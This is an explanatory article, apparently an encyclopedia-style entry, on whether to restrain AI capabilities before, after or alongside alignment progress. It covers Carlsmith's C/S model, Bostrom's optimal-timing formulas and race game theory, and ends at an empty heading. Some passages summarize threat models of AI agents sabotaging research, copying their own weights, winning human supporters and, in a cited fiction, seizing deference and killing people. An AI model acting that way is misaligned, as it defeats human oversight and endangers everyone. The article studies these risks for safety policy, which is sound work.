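# Restraining AI capabilities before, after or in step with alignment progress

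## The question of order and the three answers to it

AI alignment is the work of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend, including when the system is very capable. Nobody yet has a method they can trust to do this for systems well beyond human ability. Meanwhile, frontier developers, the companies and state projects that train the most capable models of their time, keep training stronger ones. Learning to align such systems takes time, and people disagree about when that work should happen relative to capability gains. Some would solve alignment and then scale up. Some would hold capabilities back first and solve alignment during the wait. Others would let capabilities rise in steps, each conditional on a stated safety milestone.

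They all want to avoid loss of control, in which AI systems act against human interests and people can no longer correct or stop them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines it slightly more broadly, as advanced systems coming to operate outside human control, with no clear way to regain it. This includes cases where AI systems actively undermine the controls on them and cases where people passively cede control.

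### Why time matters

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at the AI developer Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, gives the basic argument in a 2026 essay on restraint. Safety progress, which means getting better at building AI of a given capability without catastrophe, takes time. At each stage of development, people need enough safety progress to ensure that the systems they build next will not destroy humanity. If they fall short at any stage, they may not get a second attempt.

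People can avoid running short of time by doing the safety work faster or by postponing the next generation of systems. Automated alignment research, in which AI systems do most of the work, could speed this up a great deal, and Carlsmith puts much weight on it because human alignment researchers are scarce and slow. But AI systems would need time to do the research too. The argument won't persuade someone who thinks loss of control is a fantasy. Carlsmith sets that objection aside because he is writing for people who accept that the danger is realistic and have to decide what to do about it.

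### Three factors

*Paths and waystations in AI safety* (Carlsmith, 2025) presents a simple model that makes the question of order easier to state. A developer's capability frontier, C, is the most powerful AI it has built or deployed so far. Its safety range extends up to S, the most powerful AI it could build or deploy safely. The developer is safe as long as C stays at or below S.

Three factors determine whether C stays below S. Safety progress raises S and makes a given level of capability easier to build safely. It includes better ways of shaping an AI system's motives and tighter limits on what the system could do if those motives turned out bad. Risk evaluation estimates where C and S are now and where the next training run will put them. Its methods include tests for dangerous abilities, forecasts, and safety cases, which are structured arguments, with evidence, that a given system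 is safe enough for a given use. Capability restraint keeps C from passing S. It can come from a cautious company, a chip shortage, an agreement between rivals, a law or a boycott.

Carlsmith compares AI development to exploring a dark cave where some surfaces are covered in slime that releases poison gas when touched. The explorers have a heat-lamp that melts the slime harmlessly (safety progress), but the slime is hard to see and their flashlight is weak (risk evaluation). They also need the self-control to stand still until they have cleared the way (capability restraint). Even with an excellent heat-lamp, they could walk into slime that a poor flashlight failed to show them.

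As Carlsmith says, the model leaves a lot out. Capability has many dimensions. Safety is a matter of degree, so the value of S depends on how high a probability of failure people choose to tolerate. Someone who thinks AI development is safe by default might set no upper limit at all.

### Three orders

Under align-then-scale, researchers find a method for aligning very capable systems before developers build them. In the model, S climbs first and C follows. Carlsmith cites the plan of OpenAI's former "superalignment" team as an example. The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability, then use vast amounts of computing power to scale up its work and align superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, in successive rounds. The plan allowed a good deal of scaling before the main alignment work began, since a human-level researcher is itself a very capable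 system, but scaling beyond that level had to wait.

Restrain-then-align, by contrast, holds C still before anyone knows how to raise S far enough, and the alignment research happens during the hold. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a "Halt", a global moratorium on developing and deploying frontier systems until the field is justifiably confident that progress can resume without catastrophic risk. Leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group in California, also favour a pause, but they would use it to enhance human intelligence and leave alignment to the smarter people who result.

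Under the step-by-step order, C may rise to the next level once someone has shown that S reaches that level. The usual tool is the if-then commitment. A primer from the Carnegie Endowment (2024), a think tank, describes its general form as a rule that if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer delays if they are not. For example, if tests show that a new model could guide a novice through making a biological weapon, the developer holds the model back until safeguards stop users from getting that help. A later model with a different dangerous ability would go through its own test and delay.

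Align-then-scale and restrain-then-align both call for solving alignment before building dangerous systems. Restrain-then-align uses a treaty, a law or a shared decision to hold frontier development in place in the meantime. Align-then-scale has no such restraint, so it depends on the speed of the research and on developers' willingness to wait if the solution comes late.

Three variables separate the orders.

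| Order | When the slowdown comes | What ends it | Who must take part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Align, then scale | Late, or never if the research finishes in time | A method that developers trust for systems far above today's | Everyone close to building dangerous systems; a leader far enough ahead might manage alone |
| Restrain, then align | At the start, before anyone has a solution | Justified confidence that development can resume safely; some versions state no condition | Every country and company able to build dangerous systems |
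| Step by step | At each level where safeguards lag behind capabilities | Evidence that the safeguards for that level work | One developer can adopt it alone; a law or treaty can extend it to others |

The timing of a slowdown matters because nobody knows how much of the safety work for future systems researchers can do on present ones. If studying today's models can teach them to align a much stronger system, a year of delay now is about as useful as a year later. Otherwise, an early slowdown helps little. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) reports hearing the opinion that the best strategy might be to get as close to dangerous AI as possible, then stop and do the safety work there. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that a slowdown in 2023 made little sense because the models of that time were too weak to deceive or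 cheat in any significant way. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria, and thinks current models are far better to study. The risk is that people who wait for more informative models may stop too late, and the model with C and S cannot determine how close to dangerous AI is too close.

Proposals for what should end a slowdown range from formal proof of safety, through broad scientific consensus, to an ongoing comparison of the risks of continuing with what would be lost by waiting. Some advocates of a shutdown leave this question open until the world has stabilised the situation. Carlsmith thinks this skips a hard part, since any temporary regime needs a way to approve going ahead. A slowdown that never ended could still prevent catastrophe, but the result would be what Carlsmith calls "costly non-failure", in which people avoid loss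 of control but give up some of the main benefits of superintelligent AI.

Some proposals do not fit a single row of the table. *AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, includes a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported. The plan resembles restrain-then-align in that its purpose is to buy time to solve alignment, according to Rodriguez and Cox's (2026) summary of an interview with the project's Daniel Kokotajlo. But development would continue throughout, slowly and in the open, for roughly a decade. The label for such a plan matters less than when it slows development, what would end the slowdown and who has to join.

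### What a policy restrains

Grace counts three kinds of restraint as slowing down dangerous AI: reducing the general speed of progress, moving effort from riskier work to other work, and halting a category of work until people can be confident that it is safe. A policy aimed at any of these has to apply to some activity, whether research, training a model, using it internally or releasing it to the public, and a rule about one activity may leave the others unrestricted.

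The essay *We're Not Ready* considers a temporary ban that covers large training runs but permits new algorithms, more hardware and better post-training, the techniques that improve a model after its main training run. These improvements would accumulate during the ban. Once it ended, or someone found a way around it, progress might be much faster than if there had been no ban, and the international race more intense. Such a ban would probably miss more of the progress now than when the essay was written. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds that improvements in capability increasingly come from work after the initial training, although larger training runs still help.

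Internal use is easier to overlook because the public does not see it. Frontier companies use their newest models internally for weeks or months before any release. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, give the example of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a model with advanced abilities relevant to cyberattacks, which was available internally for at least six weeks before the company announced it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) predicts that the most advanced future systems will also be used internally first. METR, which evaluates frontier models, says in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) that AI agents working inside a company could try to sabotage its research, copy their own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to outside computers, or win over human supporters. Some of this could happen during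 training, and a test just before release would come too late to prevent any of it.

Rules are most visible at public release. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve companies' policies and lists conditions for halting deployment among their shared components. The Carnegie Endowment's formula is broader but less precise. It refers to a delay to deployment "and/or" development, and its effect depends heavily on which of the two a developer means. *Beware delaying public deployment* uses the fictional scenario *AI 2027* to show the danger of restraining only release. An AI system that has taken over a company's research builds a misaligned successor in late 2027, and by December company and government leaders are deferring to it. The killing comes only in 2030. A rule that covered only release would not have applied when the successor was built. Delaying release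 also has a drawback, since a wide gap between internal and public models leaves society with less chance to understand what is coming.

### One actor or many

Carlsmith also distinguishes individual restraint, which one actor can exercise alone, from collective restraint, in which several actors slow down because of some interaction with one another or with an outside body such as a regulator.

Individual restraint has two main forms. A developer that is ahead can use its lead to slow down and work on safety without falling behind. A six-month lead allows a delay of at most six months. A developer can also drop out of the race and accept that it will fall behind. It might do this because it refuses to cause a catastrophe itself, because it hopes to ease the pressure on others, or because it wants to act as it thinks everyone in its position should. A developer that drops out can still do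 safety research and publish it.

This approach is attractive because a single cautious company can adopt it immediately, without anyone's consent or a central authority over AI development. In the model, however, every developer has its own C and S, and any one of them can cause a catastrophe. A company that holds back lowers only its own C. Published safety research may raise S for everyone, but it cannot keep a rival below the line.

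Collective restraint is an answer to that problem, and it can be an agreement, a law or pressure by some actors on others. A government can bind all the companies in its country at once, as governments already do with aircraft makers and nuclear plants. No body has that power over countries, so international restraint has to rely on treaties, inspections, export controls or threats. Regulation can also restrain the companies in each country while some other mechanism restrains the countries.

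The orders depend on these forms to different degrees. A company can adopt a step-by-step policy by itself, and a leading developer might complete align-then-scale alone if its lead is long enough. But if only one developer halts, others keep advancing the frontier, so restrain-then-align restrains capabilities worldwide only if nearly everyone who could build the dangerous systems takes part.

### How the question arose

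The idea that order matters dates back at least to 2002, when the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed differential technological development, which meant delaying dangerous technologies and hastening beneficial ones, above all those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. With nanotechnology, defences should arrive before offensive uses. According to the EA Forum's *Differential progress* entry, this was originally an alternative to slowing technology as a whole. Slowing AI had little support for years. Grace wrote in December 2022 that, in her experience, even people who feared extinction from AI had mostly dismissed or ignored the idea. An open letter in 2023 called for a temporary pause, but about seven months later Marketplace's *You realized the AI you’re creating may be dangerous. Now what?* noted that it had not happened. Developers also introduced the first responsible scaling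 policies in 2023, tying further training or release to safeguards. By the count of Bengio and colleagues, twelve companies published or updated frameworks for managing such risks in 2025. In September 2026 Amodei called for "pacing", a slower rise in capabilities without a halt to training, and the chief executives of OpenAI and SpaceX, Sam Altman and Elon Musk, responded favourably, according to Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* Two months later Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still called stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable.

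## How long to wait: models that weigh delay against risk

Holding capabilities back has a downside that the model with C and S leaves out. While people wait for safer AI, some die of illnesses that a safe superintelligence might have cured, and civilisation stays exposed to other dangers such as engineered pandemics and nuclear war. Several researchers have built mathematical models that weigh these losses against the safety gained by delay.

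The most detailed model comes from Bostrom, the philosopher who proposed differential technological development. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he counts only people alive today and asks which launch date would give them the longest expected lives. He first compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. The average person has about 40 years left without superintelligence. He assumes that with it, medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give them about 1,400 years. An immediate launch would then raise life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%, because even a 3% chance of 1,400 years gives an expected 42 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33%. Bostrom compares the launch to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

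A patient can also postpone surgery until surgeons get better at it. The rest of the analysis is about how long to wait.

### The optimal delay

Let p₀ be the probability that a launch today would kill everyone. Safety research lowers this risk at a steady proportional rate r, so a launch after t years carries a risk of p₀·e^(−rt). If the risk falls by a fraction g each year, then r = −ln(1 − g), and a 10% annual fall gives an r of about 0.105. People face a yearly hazard of death m₀ before the launch and a much lower one, m₁, after a successful launch. Expected remaining years of life are then:

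E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) · (1 − p₀e^(−rt)) · (1/m₁)

The first part is the time people can expect to live before the launch. The second is the long life that follows, multiplied by the chance of surviving the wait and the chance that the launch succeeds. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best launch time:

t* = (1/r) · ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

The formula is easier to understand one year at a time. If the current launch risk is p, waiting another year lowers it by about r·p. The loss from waiting is m₀(1 − p), the chance of dying during the year and so missing a launch that would have gone well, minus a small allowance of m₁ for the year of ordinary life. Waiting is worthwhile as long as the reduction in risk exceeds this loss, and the two are equal when the risk reaches (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r). If p₀ is already at or below that threshold, t* is zero and people should launch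 at once.

Bostrom uses m₀ = 1/40 and m₁ = 1/1400. Suppose a launch today would carry a 50% risk. If research lowers the risk by only 1% a year, the risk is already below the 69% threshold for waiting, so existing people do best with an immediate launch. A delay would reduce the risk too little to make up for the deaths in the meantime. They should wait about 9.4 years if research lowers the risk by 10% a year, 3.9 years at 50% and 1.7 years at 90%. The wait is longest when research lowers the risk fast enough to justify a delay but too slowly to reach the threshold soon.

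The threshold does not depend on p₀, the starting risk. At the 10% rate, it is about 19% whether the risk starts at 50% or 95%. A higher starting risk only lengthens the wait, to 15.5 years if the risk starts at 95%. People who agree about the rate of progress and the death rate should therefore agree on the level of risk at which to launch, even if they disagree about how dangerous a launch would be today. Repeating the calculation a year later gives the same launch date, because the threshold is unchanged and the risk is a year closer to it.

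With the 50% starting risk and the 10% rate, existing people have an expected 700 years of life if the launch is immediate, about 910 if it happens at the best time for them, and about 540 if it happens after 40 years. Launching at the best time still leaves almost a one-in-five chance that everyone dies.

Bostrom also varies what people value. In the tables of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the 9.4-year wait becomes 11.3 years if people discount future years at 3%, 6.7 if they also expect life after the launch to be twice as good, and 8.4 if they are averse to gambling with their lifespans as well. If risk falls by only 1% a year, the same adjustments change the recommendation from an immediate launch to a 29-year wait, back to an immediate launch, and then to a 4.4-year wait. The recommended wait is therefore fairly stable when safety research is productive but very sensitive to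 these values when it is slow. The table entry for a 95% risk that falls by 1% a year, without discounting, looks like an error, because it is 14.3 years but the formula gives 31.4.

### Which death rate

The length of the wait depends heavily on m₀, the annual chance of dying while waiting. Bostrom's figure of 2.5% is the reciprocal of 40 remaining years of life. Carlsmith divides roughly 60 million deaths a year by about 8 billion people and gets 0.75%. He suspects that Bostrom's figure is much too high, though he says he has not fully traced the difference. If m₀ is 0.75%, with everything else unchanged, the wait at the 10% rate grows from 9.4 years to about 20, and the risk at launch falls from 19% to 6%. At the 1% rate, the best choice changes from launching immediately to waiting about 26 years.

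The two figures differ because death rates rise with age. The world's population is fairly young, so just under 0.8% of people die each year, based on Bostrom's count of 170,000 deaths a day. Yet the average person has only about 40 years left, because their yearly risk rises as they get older. A constant hazard can match only one of these facts. At 2.5% a year, 22% of the people alive today would die within a decade, about three times as many as at 0.75%. At a constant 0.75%, the average person would live another 133 years.

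If the death rate changes over time, the same derivation gives the same threshold, with each year's death rate in place of m₀. Carlsmith's figure is therefore better for a decision about the next few years. Over several decades, the people alive today would age and their death rate would rise towards Bostrom's figure, so the best wait in the 10% example is between 9.4 and 20 years.

The threshold also differs from person to person. Someone with a 10% chance of dying each year should accept a launch risk of about 48%, so if the risk starts at 50%, they would wait only four months. A healthy 20-year-old already has a death rate of about m₁ and gains no life expectancy from a launch this year rather than next, as long as the risk is falling. Bostrom concludes that old, sick or poor people should generally prefer an earlier launch than comfortable, secure people. A policy that gives extra weight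 to the worst off would therefore bring the launch forward.

### A pause after the system exists

In a model with a single rate of progress, a year of safety research is equally useful whenever it happens. Bostrom's two-phase model drops that assumption. Phase 1 lasts until someone is technically able to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he does not sharply distinguish from superintelligence. Phase 2 is any further time people choose to wait before deploying it.

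During Phase 1, researchers have to work on weaker precursors without knowing the design of the system that will matter. At the start of Phase 2 they have that system. They can run it in confinement, look for failures while slowly raising its abilities, and use it for safety research. Bostrom expects a "safety windfall" at this point, followed by slower progress because researchers will solve the easiest problems first. He divides the pause into four stages, and in his scenarios the risk falls at a different annual rate in each: very rapid progress for weeks or months (70%), fast progress for about a year (25%), several years at roughly the pace of Phase 1 (5% or 10%), and a long tail of slow fundamental research (2%).

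Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 50% when the system becomes available, the first stage lasts four months and the second lasts a year. The risk falls to 33% after the first stage and 25% after the second. The threshold also changes, because it depends on r. With Bostrom's death rate, it is 2% in the first stage, 8% in the second and 32% in the third, if research in the third stage lowers the risk by 5% a year. A 25% risk is therefore far too high to accept while progress is fast, but it is below the threshold once progress slows after sixteen months, and launching then is best for existing people.

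This example leaves out the discounting and risk aversion in Bostrom's full model, which also tends to give pauses of months or a few years. The length is sensitive to the death rate, however. At Carlsmith's 0.75%, the threshold in the third stage is about 12%, so the pause continues. If that stage lasts five years, the risk is still 19% at the end, and it falls below the threshold only when progress then slows to 2% a year. A late pause still makes sense at this lower death rate, but it lasts more than six years.

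The windfall also gives people a reason to reach Phase 2 sooner. If the first months of Phase 2 add more safety than whole years of Phase 1, people can gain by shortening Phase 1 and using some of the saved time for the pause. Where AGI would arrive in five years by default, the best plan in the model can be to launch after only 1.3 years. Bostrom summarizes this as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He doubts that anyone can change the length of Phase 1 much, since it depends largely on technical difficulty and competitive investment. Company leaders or governments might have more control over Phase 2. Amodei's case for slowing down now rather than in 2023 rests on the same idea.

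The right length for a pause also depends on conditions during it. If systems close to AGI spread the ability to make biological weapons, or raise the danger of war, each month of waiting leads to more deaths and the pause should be shorter. Better medicine reduces deaths during the wait, so the pause should be longer. Bostrom imagines that people become confident that age-related decline will slow by 90% within five years. Waiting 50 years for a very safe launch would then carry no more risk of death for them than waiting less than ten years does now.

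### Replacing the date with a policy

In another version, Bostrom assumes the decision-maker doesn't know the risk for certain. When AGI becomes available, the true risk could be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, each equally likely. Safety work lowers it through the same four stages. Each time the risk falls by another fifth, researchers run a test, which the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk.

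The decision-maker uses Bayes' rule to update their estimate after each result. By the first test, the average risk across the seven possibilities has fallen from 50% to 40%. A pass lowers the estimate to about 24%, and a fail raises it to about 64%. But one result cannot reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk, because a system at either risk level will usually pass.

Bostrom then works backwards from the end of the period in steps of about eighteen days. At each step he compares the value of launching with the value of waiting for more evidence. The solution is a policy that assigns "launch" or "wait" to every combination of time and belief. A run of passes leads to an early launch and a run of failures to a late one. On average the policy does better than the best fixed date, either because the launch comes sooner or because it is safer.

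This brings the model close to the step-by-step order. The model also assumes that the tests are informative, which real safety tests may not be, and that the people in charge are willing to act on a bad result.

### The survival of civilisation

The same reasoning works for humanity as a whole, with extinction in place of individual death. Bostrom credits Binder (2021) with a minimal model of this kind. Civilisation faces a constant background risk λ from everything other than AI, and the only goal is to reach a safe future. The best time to launch is when the proportional growth rate of the chance of success equals λ. If safety research lowers launch risk at rate r, this occurs when launch risk reaches λ/(λ + r). This is Bostrom's threshold with λ in place of m₀ and no remaining risk after a successful launch.

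Carlsmith puts the background risk at 0.1% a year, or roughly 10% over a century without AI, rounding up the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of about 6%. The table shows how much the best wait depends on whose survival is at stake. It assumes a starting risk of 50%, and each cell gives the best wait followed by the risk that remains at launch.

| Annual fall in launch risk | Individuals, Bostrom's 2.5% | Individuals, Carlsmith's 0.75% | Civilisation, 0.1% |
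|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No wait; 50% | 26 years; 39% | 170 years; 9% |
| 10% | 9.4 years; 19% | 20 years; 6% | 38 years; 0.9% |
| 50% | 3.9 years; 3.4% | 5.7 years; 1.0% | 8.4 years; 0.1% |
| 90% | 1.7 years; 1.0% | 2.2 years; 0.3% | 3.1 years; 0.04% |

Carlsmith estimates, more loosely, that another year of delay is worth it if it cuts the risk from misaligned AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point, even if safe superintelligence would end both ordinary death and every other threat to civilisation. He thinks that would be easy to achieve for some years, though perhaps not for decades. His main doubt is about the background risk, because AI itself may be making engineered pandemics more likely, and a pause would expose people to them for longer. But the first years after safe superintelligence could be hazardous too.

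The calculations also weaken some arguments for restraint. Carlsmith objects to the view that a pause is worth having even if the risk is 1% or less, whatever the rate of safety progress. If the risk starts at 1% and falls by 10% a year, civilisation does best to wait about seven months. Requiring formal proof of safety before any launch could keep civilisation exposed to other dangers long after the delay had stopped being worthwhile.

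In a model by Jones (2024), AI speeds up economic growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction while it runs. People should switch it off when the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, equals the growth rate divided by the yearly risk. With 10% growth and a 1% risk, that ratio is ten. A year of life in the United States is now worth about six times average annual consumption, and the figure rises as people get richer. If well-being grows with the logarithm of consumption, people should run the AI for 40 years and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. If the benefit of extra consumption falls off faster (a curvature of two, in the economists' measure), they should stop after four and a half years, with a risk of about 4%. At a 2% yearly risk the ratio is five, which is already less than the value of a year of life, so they should never switch the AI on.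 When Jones lets AI lower death rates as well, people will tolerate much more risk, because longer life does not lose value in the way that extra consumption does.

Houlden (2024) adds two assumptions to Jones's model. The economy grows by 2% a year even without AI, and a pause can make the AI safer. The first assumption makes running the AI less attractive and in one case cuts the best running time from 37 years to 15. In most of Houlden's cases, a six-month pause that lowers the yearly extinction risk by a twentieth or a tenth does more harm than good because it postpones very fast growth. The pause helps when extra wealth keeps its value and either people care more about the distant future or the risk falls by a tenth. When the pause can be any length, Houlden's first results included pauses of 5 and 13 years in some settings and none in others. Correcting an error in the code later revealed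 more worthwhile pauses.

### Who counts, and for what

Bostrom's short delays depend heavily on counting only existing people. Carlsmith calls it "a morally glaring omission" to ignore future people when the whole future is at risk. In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Haggstrom makes the same complaint. He also objects that most of the analysis measures people's well-being, when many of them would refuse such a gamble however long a life it offered. His third objection is that the analysis doesn't address consent, which he thinks should come from a solid majority of the world's population before anyone takes a step this large.

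Bostrom states the restriction openly and leaves the interests of future generations for later work. He has since told critics that he regards the narrow view as only one part of a more complex morality, but worth working out separately, as he did with the opposite view in earlier papers. He also thinks that governments act more as if they serve their living citizens than as if they serve everyone who might ever exist. Some defenders go further and argue that a theory that counts vast numbers of possible people gives the living almost no weight.

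A person can want a longer wait without accepting such a theory. In the example with a 50% risk falling by 10% a year, suppose people would give up a tenth of their expected lifespan for the sake of later generations. They could then wait 19.6 years instead of 9.4, and the risk of extinction at launch would fall from 19% to 6%. Expected lifespan changes slowly near its peak, so a modest concern for later generations is enough to double the delay.

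Another objection builds on footnote 21 of the paper, where Bostrom says that the probability of doom can also stand for the expected fraction of humanity that dies. On that reading, a 97% chance that everyone dies is equivalent to a plan that is certain to kill 97% of people and give the rest 1,400 years each. Nearly everyone would find the plan monstrous, but anyone who cares even slightly about the future should think the gamble is worse, because the plan leaves survivors who can rebuild.

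In reply, Bostrom says that the 97% figure shows only when a launch would raise life expectancy and was never meant as an acceptable level of risk. His later models add risk aversion and other complications. He also sees a moral difference between killing people by lottery and allowing a technology to go ahead, and some people object to unequal outcomes even when everyone had the same chance. These points about the lottery are fair, but they do not add extinction to the model. Risk aversion about one's own lifespan lowers the acceptable risk without separating the two cases, since each person faces the same odds in both. The objection applies equally to the 19% risk in the main example.

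The model also has only two outcomes, a quick death for everyone or a very long life for everyone. Bostrom notes that misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone, in which case people could tolerate a higher chance of misalignment. Critics answer that survivors might live in conditions worse than death, or that a few powerful people might keep the benefits for themselves. Either possibility would lower the acceptable risk. Bostrom also does not estimate how likely medicine is to greatly extend lives without superintelligence, although he agrees that such an advance could push the best date back considerably.

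### The burst of progress and the single decision-maker

The case for rushing to AGI and then pausing also depends on the windfall being real. Bostrom gives plausible reasons for it, but he assumed the 70% and 25% rates rather than measuring them. If risk fell by only 5% a year after the system became available, a 50% starting risk would call for a pause of almost nine years, and the launch would still carry a 32% risk. A developer that had hurried through Phase 1 in the hope of a windfall would have given up years of ordinary research.

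The models also place all the risk of catastrophe at launch, and none in building the system or studying it in confinement. METR's warning about the dangers of internal use suggests that these earlier stages are risky too. If an AGI system is dangerous to keep, every month of the pause is worse than the formula implies, and reaching that stage early is also less attractive. Bostrom allows that a real launch might be gradual rather than a single event, and he expects the main trade-offs to carry over. It is less clear that they do for a strategy that centers on holding a finished system and experimenting on it.

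Finally, somebody has to be able to choose the date. Bostrom says that nobody has full control over the timing and that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, partly because a badly run pause could do more harm than good. Actors also face different background risks. In Binder's model, a government that fears destruction in a nuclear war might put its own background risk at 1% a year, compared with 0.1% for humanity. If launch risk fell by 10% a year, that government would be willing to launch at a risk of about 9%, while humanity as a whole should wait until the risk fell to about 1%. A new safety technique could then make things worse by lowering the risk just enough for that government to go ahead.

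Bostrom thinks one of the more attractive ways to bring about a late pause is for the leading developer to use up its lead, but he puts current leads at a small number of months. Even at the first stage's 70% rate, a three-month pause would reduce a 50% risk only to about 37%. The sixteen-month pause in the earlier example would require a much longer lead, or rivals who also agreed to wait.

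## Why one developer's restraint depends on its rivals

In Bostrom's models of delay, a single decision-maker picks the launch date. Real developers have rivals, so one that waits may let another launch first. Whether waiting still makes sense depends on what the rival does and on what each side expects the other to do.

### A race between two developers

People often describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two developers does better by rushing ahead whatever the other does, although both would be better off if they slowed down together. On this view, each rushes because it trusts its own safety work more than its rival's and wants to win if nothing goes wrong. Only something outside the game, such as an enforceable agreement, could then hold them back.

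Carlsmith thinks the race may be closer to a stag hunt, a game in which two hunters can catch a stag if they work together, and either can catch a hare alone. Each does best by hunting the stag if the other joins in, and by hunting a hare if the other doesn't. It is stable for both to hunt the stag or for both to hunt hares, but both hunters prefer the stag.

He gives an example with two countries. If your country rushes and builds superintelligence first, there is a 50% chance of extinction. If the rival builds it first, the chance is 60%. If neither rushes, the eventual risk is only 10%. To tell which game this is, we also need to know how much you value the futures in which people survive. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a world order led by your country is worth 1, one led by the rival is worth 0.4, a shared one is worth 0.7, and extinction is worth 0. If both countries rush, each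 finishes first half the time. Your expected payoffs are then:

| | Rival goes slow | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| You go slow | 0.63 | 0.16 |
| You rush | 0.50 | 0.33 |

If the rival goes slow, going slow is also better for you, because a 90% chance of the shared order is worth 0.63 and a 50% chance of your own is worth 0.50. If the rival rushes, going slow gives you a 40% chance of an order worth 0.4, or 0.16. Rushing is better, because it gives you the average of 0.50 and 0.16, which is 0.33. If the rival's payoffs mirror yours, with each side thinking its own project is the safer one, going slow together and rushing together are both stable, because neither side gains by switching alone.

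If the shared order is worth less than about 0.56, rushing is better even against a slow rival. The game is then a prisoner's dilemma as long as the shared order is worth at least 0.4, the value of a rival's order, because both countries would still prefer going slow together to rushing together.

Restraint also depends on how much safety the slowdown gains. With the shared order valued at 0.7, going slow is the best reply to a slow rival only if the joint slowdown brings the risk below about 29%. Starting from 50%, and ignoring deaths during the wait, this takes a little over five years if safety research cuts the remaining risk by 10% a year, and about ten months if it cuts it by 50% a year. If research is slow, a short pause therefore gives neither side a good reason to stick to it.

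Neither country knows what the other will do. With the payoffs in the table, going slow is the better choice only if a country thinks its rival is at least 57% likely to go slow too. This is why Carlsmith warns that pessimism can be self-fulfilling. A country that assumes its rival won't go slow won't do so either, which confirms the rival's own suspicions.

The table assumes that only the first system matters. If instead both countries finish their systems and each system can independently cause extinction, the combined risk is 80%. Rushing against a rival that rushes then gives you 0.14, slightly less than the 0.16 from holding back, so holding back is best whatever the rival does. Carlsmith mentions this possibility.

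Grace argues that coordination is often more ordinary than the prisoner's dilemma suggests. People all over the world avoid eating sand, for example, because hardly anyone wants to eat it. Countries have also barely pursued cloning or genetically modifying humans, though Grace thinks these technologies would make them more competitive and knows of no explicit agreement against them. Developers would likewise have little reason to build a kind of AI that they believed would probably destroy them, but all of them would have to believe it.

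### Players who see a different game

A player who thinks the risk is zero has different payoffs. Rushing gives this player 1 instead of 0.7 against a slow rival, and 0.7 instead of 0.4 against a rushing one, so they will rush in either case. They get 0.7 whether both players rush or both go slow, so even a small benefit from getting AI sooner makes them prefer that both rush. As Carlsmith notes, such a player would not want an agreement to slow down even if everyone else kept it. This is worse than a prisoner's dilemma, where both sides want the agreement.

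Restraint is harder to sustain in a stag hunt with more players. Suppose one rushing rival spoils restraint for everyone, and each rival independently has a 90% chance of going slow. With five rivals, the chance that all of them go slow is 59%, just above the 57% needed to make restraint worthwhile. With six, it is 53%, so rushing becomes the better choice even though each rival is still likely to go slow.

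Developers can also be wrong about who is ahead. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a behavioural experiment in which participants were more likely to choose unsafe development when they were behind, and also based their choices on what their opponent had done earlier. The game was highly simplified, and companies may behave differently from individual participants. But if the pattern holds, a developer that wrongly thinks it is behind could take unnecessary safety risks and provoke its rival to do the same. A developer that overestimates its lead could plan a pause that it has no time to finish.

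### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), an early formal model, assumes that safety slows a team down. In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

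A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster and 1 − e if another team succeeds, where e measures the enmity between teams. When e is 0, teams don't care who wins, and when e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s·e to it. But the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in those cases it has made a disaster more likely by ε. The gain and the loss balance when:

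s = μ/(e·n)

Teams choose complete safety if μ/(e·n) is above 1, where n is the number of teams, e is the enmity between them, and μ reflects how much skill matters to the result. Otherwise, the risk of disaster is 1 − μ/(e·n). More teams or more enmity raise the risk. A higher μ lowers it, because skipping precautions then gains a team less.

Armstrong and colleagues also find, to their surprise, that information can make the race more dangerous. When teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take the most risk. When everyone's capability is public, the leader is only as careful as its lead allows. For μ = 2, their formulas give these risks of disaster:

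| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | All capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Adding teams raises the risk, with one exception. If teams know only their own capability and μ is high, adding teams can lower it, because a weak and reckless team is then less likely to win.

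These results depend on a very simple model of a race. Each team chooses its safety level once and cannot react to what the others do. No team can stop, and waiting produces no new safety knowledge.

### Rivals who can watch and respond

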